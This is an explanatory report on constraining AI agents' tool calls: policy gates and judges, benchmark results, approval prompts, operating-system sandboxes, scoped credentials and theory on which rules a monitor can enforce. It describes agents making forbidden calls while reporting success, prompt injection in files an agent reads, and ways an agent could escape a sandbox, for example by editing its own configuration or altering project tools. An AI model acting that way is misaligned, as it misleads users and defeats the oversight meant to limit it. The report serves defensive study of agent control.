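To enforce P1 as the operator wrote it, the gate has to use a judge. One such judge is DynaGuard, which Kamath and colleagues tested as an alternative to Agent-C. It reads a policy in plain English and decides whether the agent's output complies. The operator doesn't have to translate anything into a formal language, and the policy can cover rudeness, confidentiality or anything else that can be described in English. But the operator has to trust the judge to be accurate on texts nobody has seen yet.

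Kamath and colleagues found that DynaGuard let an agent open a customer's order before identifying the customer. With openly available Qwen models, agents followed the policy in 73.8% of runs under DynaGuard, 82.3% under AgentSpec and 100% under Agent-C, compared with 37.8% with no gate. The comparison puts DynaGuard at a disadvantage, because the test policies were largely rules about order and payment, which a program can check exactly. P1 would be a fairer test, because Agent-C cannot itself decide what counts as personal data.

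A sensible gate for P1 would therefore run the exact check first. If the recipient is on the approved list, the email can go without any judgement, and only emails to other people reach the judge. FORGE supports this, since its rules can call a classifier as one condition among several. However, Palumbo and colleagues point out that a Datalog condition is either true or false, so the operator has to pick a cut-off, and the rule then treats a text barely past it the same as an obvious case.

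| What the rules use | What they can express | What they cannot express | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call and the current data | P2 and P3, if a database records transfers and revocations | Order of the agent's steps, origin of data | The database, and that every call reaches the gate |
| History and origin of data | All of that, plus order and origin | Meaning, except by using origin as a substitute | Also the record of events and of what depends on what |
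| A judge's decision | P1, and other rules about meaning | Any rule with certainty | Also the judge's accuracy |

### What checking does to task success

Four sets of experiments suggest that whether a gate reduces the number of tasks the agent completes depends on what the tools do with a forbidden call. The experiments use the benchmark τ²-bench (tau-squared bench) or its predecessor, τ-bench, in which one model plays a customer and the agent has to handle the request under a company's written policy.

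Reddy and colleagues found that simple gates can raise task success. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, 50 airline tasks with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts without gates and 42.0% with four gates. When they repeated the test with 15 new attempts per task, the difference was almost the same, at 30.8% against 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it was expected to complete five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%.

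The gates raised success because the airline's tools are permissive. The cancellation tool checks only that a booking exists before cancelling it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The agent gets no error and reports success, but the database is now wrong, and the benchmark counts the task as failed. Without gates, 78% of failures were silent in this way. A gate that blocks the cancellation leaves the booking intact, so the agent can still reach the right outcome. In the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

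Most of the benefit came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. The check on baggage blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were legitimate, and the agent did slightly better when Reddy and colleagues removed it from a larger set of five gates. Both gates were deterministic, but a deterministic gate will repeat the same mistake if someone has misread the baggage policy when writing its rule.

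The gates also did not improve results on the benchmark's retail tasks. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes and return an error, which leaves little for a gate to add. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This difference is within the range of chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked retries the retail tool would have accepted. They wrote and tested the airline gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

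LeanGuard was tested more broadly, with results less favourable to gates. Sankar and colleagues turned the policies for an airline, a shop and a telephone company into 45 rules, and ran five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because nobody could check afterwards whether a customer had consented. With LeanGuard, they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation and 70.9% when it explained its refusals. Only the drop to 68.9% is statistically significant.

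Sankar and colleagues counted violations with the same policy that LeanGuard enforces, so the count of zero holds "by construction", as they acknowledge. It confirms that no forbidden call got past the gate, but it can't show whether the 45 rules capture everything the companies wanted. To check that, they used a judge to compare the runs with the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and explanations. The judge is one of the tested models and made some clear mistakes, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the benefit isn't limited to violations as the gate defines them.

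FORGE did better with stronger models. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the airline and shop tasks, four times each. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Nearly all of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked at least one call. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5.

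| Study | Airline tasks, without and with the gate | Shop tasks, without and with the gate | Did breaking the enforced policy count as failure in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 29.6%, 42.0% | 62.5%, 57.8% (eight tasks) | No |
| Sankar and colleagues (with explanations) | 68.8%, 71.2% | 73.9%, 66.0% | No |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7%, 81.5% | 86.3%, 87.4% | No |
| Kamath and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 42.0%, 43.5% | 76.5%, 80.5% | Yes |

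In the three studies that used the benchmark's own score, results improved more on the airline tasks than on the shop tasks, which fits the explanation about permissive tools. The score is independent of the gates' code but not of the companies' policies, because agents are scored against the outcome that a rule-abiding agent would reach. A gate that enforces those policies therefore also helps the agent score well.

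In their evaluation of Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent finished it and kept to the policy throughout. On the shop tasks with the largest Qwen model they tested, Agent-C raised success by this measure from 25.5% to 53.3%. But the unguarded agent kept to the policy in only 37.7% of runs, so its score could not have exceeded 37.7% however many tasks it finished. Some of the improvement comes from finishing more tasks and some from including compliance in the definition of success, and the published totals don't separate the two. The 100% conformance figure is also measured against the same policy that Agent-C enforces.

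Stricter policies can prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on a second benchmark with a policy that let the agent read data but not change it, and the completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It didn't fall in the telephone company's tasks, which rarely require a change. Palumbo and colleagues compared two FORGE policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads). One policy blocked consequential actions whenever the agent had read anything untrusted, and the completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 33.2%. The other checked whether the user had requested the particular effect and where its target came from, and completion was 62.5%. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, by the benchmark's own count, so the stricter one added almost no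 protection.

FORGE's median decision on the customer service tasks took under a millisecond. The larger delays come from the model trying again after a refusal. In a system of five agents that look up drug labels, ungated agents made 40 accesses without a supervisor's approval in 15 runs. FORGE stopped all such access. Every run still reached the right answer, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59 because agents had to go back and request approval.

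### Asking a person

A gate can also escalate a call to a person, who decides whether to allow it. This suits calls that are permitted only with consent. Such calls are common, and 338 of those that LeanGuard stopped were changes the customer hadn't confirmed. Escalation suits P2 less well, because P2 forbids exceeding the $500 cap. If a person can approve a higher amount, the operator's actual rule is to ask above $500. Operators may prefer that rule, but they should choose it deliberately.

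An approval has to apply to one particular action. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact call, its arguments, the state of the data and the details shown to the user, and accepts it only once. If the user approves $150 for the plumber, the assistant cannot use that approval for $180, for another payee, or for a second payment. The approval also expires after ten minutes in one set of policies.

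The person needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and file systems, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. For the plumber's transfer, a useful prompt would give the payee's name, the amount, the total already sent today, the cap, and the document from which the assistant took the account number. The wording can also push people towards approving, so for an experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies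 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that described each action without recommending approval.

In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of prompts. Chen and Lin cite a figure of 93%, but neither figure proves that users are careless.

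Tests with commands known to be dangerous are much better evidence. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline supports the fatigue hypothesis proposed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers. But fatigue cannot explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending fewer prompts would leave most of the problem in place. Prompts that people cannot interpret are a likely cause.

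Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier that reviews the commands. Hyrax reports that it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and let 116 through. The rate stayed level through the session. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier. Because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, the catch rate also has to be read together with the number of harmless commands blocked. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach that promises both few prompts and high security, and as one that no product had adopted. The claim about adoption is now out of date, because Anthropic has made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans.

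Other remedies leave the decision with the user but change when they are asked. One has the user approve a plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests they read plans more carefully, although they may simply have more opinions about plans. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent is made to follow it, so the gate still has to compare each call with the approved plan. Remembering an earlier "always allow" also reduces prompts, but it gradually widens what the agent may do. Approving commands automatically inside a sandbox avoids this widening, provided the operator has configured the sandbox correctly.

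*From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes confirming the goal and scope before work starts, letting low-risk actions run while risky ones wait for approval, and using checkpoints to make mistakes reversible. Checkpoints can restore files, but they can't unsend an email and do little to recover transferred money that the recipient has already spent, so it makes most sense to reserve the user's attention for emails and transfers.

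## Limiting the environment, the network and the credentials

A gate checks tool calls, but a single call can have any number of effects. Suppose the email assistant also has a command line, so that it can compare invoices with payments. It writes a script and proposes the call `python3 reconcile.py`. The script might add up the invoices in one folder or copy every document the user owns to a website, and the gate receives the same line of text either way. Giving the gate the script as well would help in simple cases, but a script can download or generate more code while it runs.

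In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, recommends enforcing limits in the operating system. The reason is that the harness can neither observe nor control a program once it has started, while the operating system's limits cover every program in a sandbox, however it started. Operators can't simply forbid scripts, because a coding agent has to run the code it writes to find out whether it works.

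Without such limits, an agent can do nearly everything the user who started it can do. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, commands that GitLab's agents run on a developer's computer can open any file, inside or outside the project, and contact any server. They can read all but three of the session's environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start. Developers often use these variables to store API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to an online service.

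### What the operating system can block

File limits determine which folders a program can read and which it can change. The operating system enforces them, since programs open files through it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives its commands an additional identity. A write succeeds only if both the user and that identity have permission to change the file. Every program that a command starts inherits the limit. This prevents changes outside the permitted folders but not damage inside them.

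Network limits are easier to get wrong. OpenAI wanted a Windows sandbox that people could install without administrator rights, so it could not use the firewall. The first version instead changed the network settings that developer tools use, sending their traffic to a dead address. Most tools then failed to connect, as intended, but a program that ignored the settings could still get through, so the block was closer to an instruction in a prompt than to a restriction. Wiesen calls it "advisory" and points out that many well-meant programs ignore these settings.

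The current version of Codex on Windows uses the firewall. Windows could not apply a firewall rule to the agent's commands alone while they ran under the user's own account, so Codex creates a separate account for them and blocks all outgoing traffic from it. This stops any program under that account from uploading or downloading, but installation requires administrator rights.

Process isolation separates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer. A container gives them their own view of the files and running programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. NVIDIA's red team recommends virtual machines because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to escape the sandbox.

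Which of these restrictions apply can depend on where the user starts the agent. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* compares several ways of running agents on its platform. Automated jobs on GitLab's runners get a virtual machine, a sandbox and network lists. Agents in a developer's editor or command line get none of these and rely mainly on the user approving commands. If the sandbox for an automated job can't start, GitLab by default lets the job continue without it, so someone has to check that the sandbox is active.

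### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains the default limits for an agent working in a Git repository, a project folder in which the program Git tracks changes.

Codex can edit files inside the project without asking, but certain folders stay read-only, including `.codex` and `.git`. The `.codex` folder contains Codex's own configuration, and an agent that could write there might loosen its own limits for a later session. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If the agent could write a hook, the user's next Git command might run it outside the sandbox.

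Reading is much less restricted. Codex's commands can read almost anything the user can. OpenAI judged that limiting reads to the project would break too many ordinary workflows, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the computer. It acknowledges that files containing API keys may therefore be readable.

Network access is off by default, which makes open read access less dangerous because a command that reads an API key can't upload it directly. An operator who turns the network on should therefore also reconsider read access. Even with the network off, a secret that a command prints can still leave the computer, because the harness passes the command's output to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers.

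Switching off the network also stops Codex from downloading the libraries a project needs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version handles this by splitting the work into two phases. The first, setup, has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still get around these limits by altering a development tool stored inside the project folder, where it has permission to write. The user might not notice, and when their editor next runs the tool, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox restricts the agent's commands, but not what other programs later do with the files those commands create or change. OpenAI relies on the model's training to reduce this risk.

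Running the commands in a virtual machine wouldn't solve the problem if the user's editor still opened the same project folder. OpenAI chose not to use one for local work because a developer's laptop often has a particular set of tools that would take effort to reproduce elsewhere. Codex instead restricts commands in the developer's existing environment.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code:

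- Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the project folder.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The Codex defaults meet the first two and part of the third. Wiesen lists three protected folders in the Windows version: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. NVIDIA's rule covers the configuration of any application involved, including instruction files that other agents read and settings that launch external tools. Projects often contain such files for several products, so a short list of protected folders, like any denylist, will probably miss some.

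NVIDIA also wants this block to be absolute, with no prompt that lets a user approve an exception. Anyone who needs to change the configuration would have to edit the file by hand. The strictness makes sense because a bad configuration file can outlast the session that created it and, if it is in a shared repository, can affect everyone who copies the project.

For other exceptions, NVIDIA's red team accepts case-by-case approval but rejects letting an action run repeatedly after one approval. That conflicts with the "don't ask again" option in products such as Claude Code. Asking each time would produce more prompts, and people already approve nearly all the prompts they get. To make prompts rare, the red team proposes allowing routine work inside the project folder without asking.

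NVIDIA and OpenAI largely agree on read access to files. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project but doesn't make it mandatory. GitLab's sandbox takes a middle course by blocking the folder that usually contains login keys. NVIDIA bases its list on the red team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops, so the ranking is expert judgement. The ranking does fit Chen and Lin's finding that lists of forbidden commands are full of gaps. NVIDIA argues that limits in the operating system should make such lists redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

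A sandbox for commands doesn't necessarily restrict the agent application itself. On a Mac, Apple's privacy permissions determine which files and other applications a program can reach. Under30CEO, a business site, reports that Apple is splitting one broad permission into separate settings for controlling the device and accessing data. The change is part of macOS 27.3, which was being tested in November 2026. A label on the more powerful setting warns that it overrides built-in protections. Users can require an application to request approval each time, and an indicator appears when one application is controlling another. The operating system enforces the user's choice, but a user who grants full access at the prompt, despite the clearer warning, still gives the agent as much reach as before.

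### A single way out

The email assistant can't work offline because it needs to reach the mail service and the bank. The safest arrangement is a single route with a check on it.

Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes this design for agents that run in a data centre. Each session runs in an isolated environment whose network rules block all traffic except to one gateway. The gateway supplies the tools and checks every call against a policy. An agent can write any script, but the script's requests also have to pass through the gateway. This removes the main weakness of a gate in the harness, which is that it covers only the calls the harness handles.

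Brooker works at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product built this way. His argument is strongest on what the network rules guarantee, but the gateway's policy still has to be correct. His sample policy allows refunds under $500. Like the list entries for P2, it keeps no running total, so it would allow a thousand refunds of $499. Brooker also notes that the tools behind the gateway must not have unexpected side effects.

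Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, applies a similar idea to a laptop. The agent program runs as usual, but its commands go to a separate Linux system. That system can reach the outside only through folders the user has shared with it and a proxy that forwards requests only to servers on an allowlist. Willison keeps the agent outside the sandbox so that its commands can't modify the agent or its immediate surroundings. This also makes the boundary easier to inspect.

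A proxy can check more than the address. NVIDIA says its OpenShell software also checks the port and the program making the connection. An operator could then let the mail program reach the mail server but refuse a script the same connection. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### What each permitted destination adds

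Each server on an agent's allowlist may be able to contact other servers, store material for somebody else to collect, or carry out actions on request. According to a GitLab security analysis reported by InfoQ (2026), an agent that takes over a permitted service can use that service's connections. The agent's reach is therefore the permitted servers plus whatever they can be made to do or contact, which the operator may have no way to list.

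Some permitted destinations don't appear in the operator's list. GitLab's sandbox always permits four, including the GitLab server and the computer that hosts the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* adds that the network boundary includes supporting services such as the domain name system, which translates server names into addresses. Each lookup sends a small amount of text to another machine, so NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to designated servers.

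Narrower entries help. Vercel, a hosting company, gives the example of permitting one storage folder instead of a cloud provider's whole network. But many proxies can distinguish only server names. Reading a post on a social media site and publishing one use the same server name, so an operator with such a proxy has to permit both or neither, even though an agent that has just opened a confidential file should probably be able only to read.

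### Credentials for one task

A credential limits what the agent can do at the service that accepts it, and the service enforces that limit. The limit therefore applies even when a network allowlist can't distinguish between actions. For example, the agent may be able to reach a site but lack the authority to publish there.

OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams describes how to narrow that authority in steps. When someone gives an agent a task, the company's systems issue a task token that records who started the task and what it is for. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one kind of action at one service. Anything more sensitive requires a new grant. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains an instruction to disable a security test. The agent might follow the instruction and propose a harmful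 change, but it has no authority to merge the change into the main code.

Short credential lifetimes also help with P3, the rule that nothing goes out after the user revokes access. If the revocation notice never reaches the bank, a 15-minute credential can be used for at most 15 more minutes, provided that the system issuing credentials has received the notice and does not renew the credential.

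Another precaution is to keep the credential away from the agent. Willison's proxy adds the API key to a request after the request has left the sandbox, so no command can read or copy the key. The agent can still use the key by sending requests through the proxy. The proxy adds the key even when the agent asks the mail service to send a foolish message.

The proxy also has to send each key only to the right place. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in a product with this design. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a change to a third-party add-on could have sent keys to destinations the developer had never approved. The virtual machine around the agent would not have prevented this, because the keys were outside it.

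### The email assistant, one limit at a time

Suppose the assistant runs on the user's laptop with its two tools and a command line, and the keys for the mail service and the bank are in environment variables. A gate in the harness enforces the three rules on the assistant's tool calls but cannot control its scripts. The operator then adds limits one at a time.

| Limit added | What it removes | What the assistant can still do |
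|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Use a script to read or change any file, contact any server, and email or pay anyone |
| Writes only to the invoice folder | Changes to the gate's rules and to other documents | Upload the personnel folder to any server; email or pay anyone from a script |
| Network access only to the mail service and the bank | Uploads to any other server | Email the personnel folder to a stranger; pay anyone from a script |
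| A virtual machine that contains only the invoice folder and the two keys | Access to the personnel folder and other programs | Email invoices or old messages to a stranger; pay anyone from a script |
| A gateway that holds the keys and enforces the three rules | Emails and payments that avoid the rules | Send personal data that the judge misses; pay $500 a day to each of any number of people |
| A payment credential for one plumber, up to $200 in total, valid for one hour | Payments to anyone else, above $200 or after the hour | Send personal data that the judge misses; pay the plumber for work never done |

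A useful measure for such a comparison is what OpenAI's guide calls the maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before another independent decision is required. For payments, the first three limits leave this maximum unchanged, because a script with the bank key can still empty the account. The gateway caps payments to each recipient at $500 a day but doesn't cap the number of recipients, so ten strangers could receive $5,000 in total. Only the last limit lowers the maximum to $200.

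The limits help less with email, because the mail service has to remain reachable and none of them can distinguish a harmless sentence from one that reveals which colleague is ill. The virtual machine does reduce what the assistant can disclose, because the assistant can't email a personnel file it can't open. For P1, keeping data from the assistant is more dependable than judging every message, but only if the assistant doesn't need the data for its work.

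### Limits that change with each call

All but the last of these limits stay the same from one task to the next. The user might want the assistant to send a spreadsheet to the accountant today and keep it private tomorrow. A fixed sandbox has to either allow sending it on both days or block it on both.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) proposes a way to set limits for each tool call, because a tool may do more than its description states. For example, a tool that saves a file might also report the file's size to an outside server. The reporting may be harmless for public code but not for a company's secret project, and an agent can't detect it from the description.

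The design combines an analysis of the tool's code with many small sandboxes inside the tool:

1. The tool's developer puts a sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file. Each sandbox receives its limits as part of the call.
2. A program analyses the code without running it and lists every kind of effect the tool could have. It also checks that no effect lacks a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the limits it receives.
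3. When the agent proposes a call, software on the user's side compares the list of effects with the policy. It refuses the call or sends it on with limits for that occasion.
4. The sandbox checks the actual file or address just before the operation.

Neither the analysis nor the small sandboxes would be enough alone. The analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but not which ones, because the file name is supplied only when the tool is called. The small sandboxes can check the name, but the developer might have left out a sandbox.

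Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one session, the agent copied a settings file into a project and published the project. In the harmful version, the file contained an API key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
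| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the publishing example, the prototype can hide the settings file from the publishing command, which still publishes the rest of the project. This is better than a refusal. However, the researchers tested only six cases, which they chose to illustrate the problem. They also gave the prototype a suitable policy for each case, while the fixed sandbox had one policy throughout. The test therefore shows that the prototype can enforce a good policy, but not how to find one.

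Several practical obstacles remain. Developers have to change their tools, and the user needs attestation, which is signed evidence that the server is running the code that the program analysed. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably, so the checker would probably refuse more harmless calls. The analysis also stops where a tool hands work to a database, a web service or a shell command.

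Adam and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the policies from the user's request. The limits would then depend on fallible judgement again, because a model can misread a request. But if the model wrote the policy before the agent read any emails or documents, text planted in them could not influence the limits.

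## What a check on actions can guarantee

A proof about the gate for P2, the daily cap on transfers, can cover every sequence of transfers the agent might propose, whereas an operator who tests the gate on a thousand transfers still doesn't know what it will do with the next one. But such proofs exist only for some kinds of rule, and they rest on assumptions that somebody has to check. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs around 2000, and a good part of it also applies to agents.

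### Rules that only forbid

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows at some finite point, after which nothing can repair it. P2 is a safety property. Once two transfers of $300 have gone to the plumber on one day, the total is over the $500 cap, and no later action changes that. Stated exactly, a set *P* of permitted sequences of actions is a safety property if

for every sequence *x* outside *P*, some finite beginning *u* of *x* has no continuation in *P*.

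The beginning *u* is a bad prefix. The shortest bad prefixes for P3, the rule about revoked access, end with the first message sent after the user revokes access.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can't allow a violation on the basis that later steps will correct it, because it has no information about the future and the program might end before taking those steps. It can also reject a forbidden sequence only after finitely many steps.

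Some ordinary rules fail this test. Schneider's example is a rule that a shop's customers must receive the service they paid for. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing, and it is not certain at any finite point that delivery will never come. Rules about what an observer can infer also fail, because checking them requires comparing several possible runs and a monitor follows only one. The scheduling assistant breaks such a rule when the difference between two truthful offers reveals a job interview.

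A monitor can't enforce some safety properties, either. "Nobody waits more than sixty seconds for the printer" has a clear moment of violation, but a monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. P3 involves both. The gate can't prevent the user from revoking access, but it doesn't need to, because it can prevent the sending that would follow.

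If several monitors run side by side, each enforcing its own safety property, together they enforce all of them. An operator can therefore write and check P2 and P3 separately. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original one, and the strictest possible rule forbids everything.

### Holding an action back

Stopping the program is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what a monitor gains if it can do more, comparing four kinds. The first can only end the program. The second can also suppress single actions, while the third can end the program or insert actions of its own. The fourth, the edit automaton, can both suppress and insert actions.

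One definition of enforcement, written to compare monitors, has two requirements. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is of little use, because a monitor that blocks everything satisfies it.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The automaton holds each payment until its confirmation arrives, and never releases the payment if none does, so nobody outside observes an unconfirmed payment. If a program always confirms its payments, they all still go through, but later.

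However, Ligatti and colleagues point out that the delay can change the behaviour of an interactive program, which needs the result of one action before it takes the next. An agent is such a program. If the assistant confirms a payment only after the bank returns a receipt, the monitor waits for the confirmation while the assistant waits for the receipt, and both wait indefinitely.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

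Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, adapts these ideas to a gate in front of irreversible tool calls. In this theory, a gate is a program that receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and any scores from judges. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. It cannot undo an action or delay one.

The gate is sound if the actions that run never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it passes every action unchanged, at the moment the agent proposes it, whenever the agent's proposals obey the rule throughout. For any rule that permits at least one sequence, Ray proves that

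a sound and transparent gate exists ⇔ the rule is a safety property ∧ a program can decide whether any finite history still complies.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. If a program can decide whether a history complies with the rule, the gate runs that program on the history plus the proposed action and refuses the action exactly when the extended history would not comply. The actions that run therefore never break the rule, and the gate never refuses a compliant agent.

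The other half assumes that a gate enforces a rule that isn't a safety property and derives a contradiction:

1. Because the rule isn't a safety property, there is an infinite forbidden sequence *x* without a bad prefix. Every finite beginning of *x* is also the beginning of some permitted sequence.
2. The agent proposes the actions of *x* one after another. At each step, the gate has received only a beginning of *x*, which it can't tell apart from the beginning of a permitted sequence.
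3. A transparent gate has to allow the next action of a permitted sequence, so it allows the next action of *x*.
4. The gate therefore allows every action of *x*, and the forbidden sequence runs in full. The gate isn't sound.

Letting the gate decide partly at random or substitute one action for another doesn't help. Sending refused calls to a person fits the theory only if that person always returns a permitted action. Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes, as people did in the earlier studies of approval prompts.

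A transparent gate cannot enforce the rule about confirmed payments. When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may still follow, so the gate has to let the payment through. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already left and the gate cannot take it back. The edit automaton avoided this problem only because it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived.

An operator who wants confirmed payments can change the rule to "no payment before its confirmation", a safety property that a gate can enforce exactly. A deadline, such as "a confirmation within an hour of each payment", is less useful. It is also a safety property, but a gate can neither stop the hour from passing nor make the agent confirm.

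P2 and P3 pass both parts of the test, so a gate can enforce them exactly. The guarantee covers every sequence of calls, including those written by an attacker, if the clock is right, the revocation notice arrives and every relevant call reaches the gate. The proof doesn't establish these conditions, so an operator has to secure them by other means.

### Checking the rules before using them

An operator with a long policy may want a program to check whether a given rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that if the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every policy.

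Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a policy can imitate a program and block something only if that program eventually halts. The advance check is then impossible, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. The gate could still enforce such a policy easily, since each call needs just one more step of the imitation.

The advance check becomes possible if the language is narrower. In Ray's restricted version, counters only go up, each check compares a counter with a fixed number, and no check compares one recipient's total with another's. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

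- A total above the cap can never come back down, so its exact size stops mattering. With a cap of 500 whole dollars, the analysis needs 502 values: 0 to 500, and "more than 500".
- The recipients don't affect one another, so if any of them can exceed the cap, a run that contains only that recipient's transfers shows it. The analysis can follow one imaginary recipient instead of thousands.

A checker for this language needs a manageable amount of memory, but it may need a great deal of time. P2 and P3 both fit this language. P2 doesn't need a counter that resets at midnight, because each day gets a new counter. If an operator decides that a refund should restore part of the cap, the counter can go down, and this proof no longer covers the policy. The gate would work as before, but the operator would have no guarantee that a tool can analyse the rules.

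Checking an entire script before it runs is harder than checking one proposed transfer. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a checker that has only the program's code and must back each approval with machine-checkable evidence. He proves that no finite set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. A program that tries to solve a puzzle, and does something forbidden only if it succeeds, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One of his examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe.

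Monitoring a program as it runs catches every forbidden action when it happens. A time limit also makes it possible to determine in advance whether a program will take a forbidden action within that limit, but for some programs this check takes about as long as running them for the whole limit. Pérez-Acle reports that such difficult cases were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and that they arise mainly when somebody constructs them on purpose. A gatekeeper can also avoid having to judge every program, for example by using a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For an agent that writes its own scripts, the theorem is a reason to prefer checking actions as they happen over approving the code in advance.

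### When the rule needs a judge

P1, the rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, is also a safety property, since no later action can undo the email. But the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, so it can guarantee only that violations stay below some rate, not that they never happen.

The judge gives each email a score *s*, and the gate blocks the email if *s* ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Two error rates result:

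- β, the miss rate, is the share of forbidden emails that score below θ.
- α, the false-block rate, is the share of permitted emails that score θ or more.

Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray applies a 1933 result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, which shows that for a given body of information and a tolerated miss rate, no rule or combination of judges can achieve a false-block rate below a certain minimum. An operator who finds the trade-off unacceptable needs more information or a judge that makes better use of the information it has.

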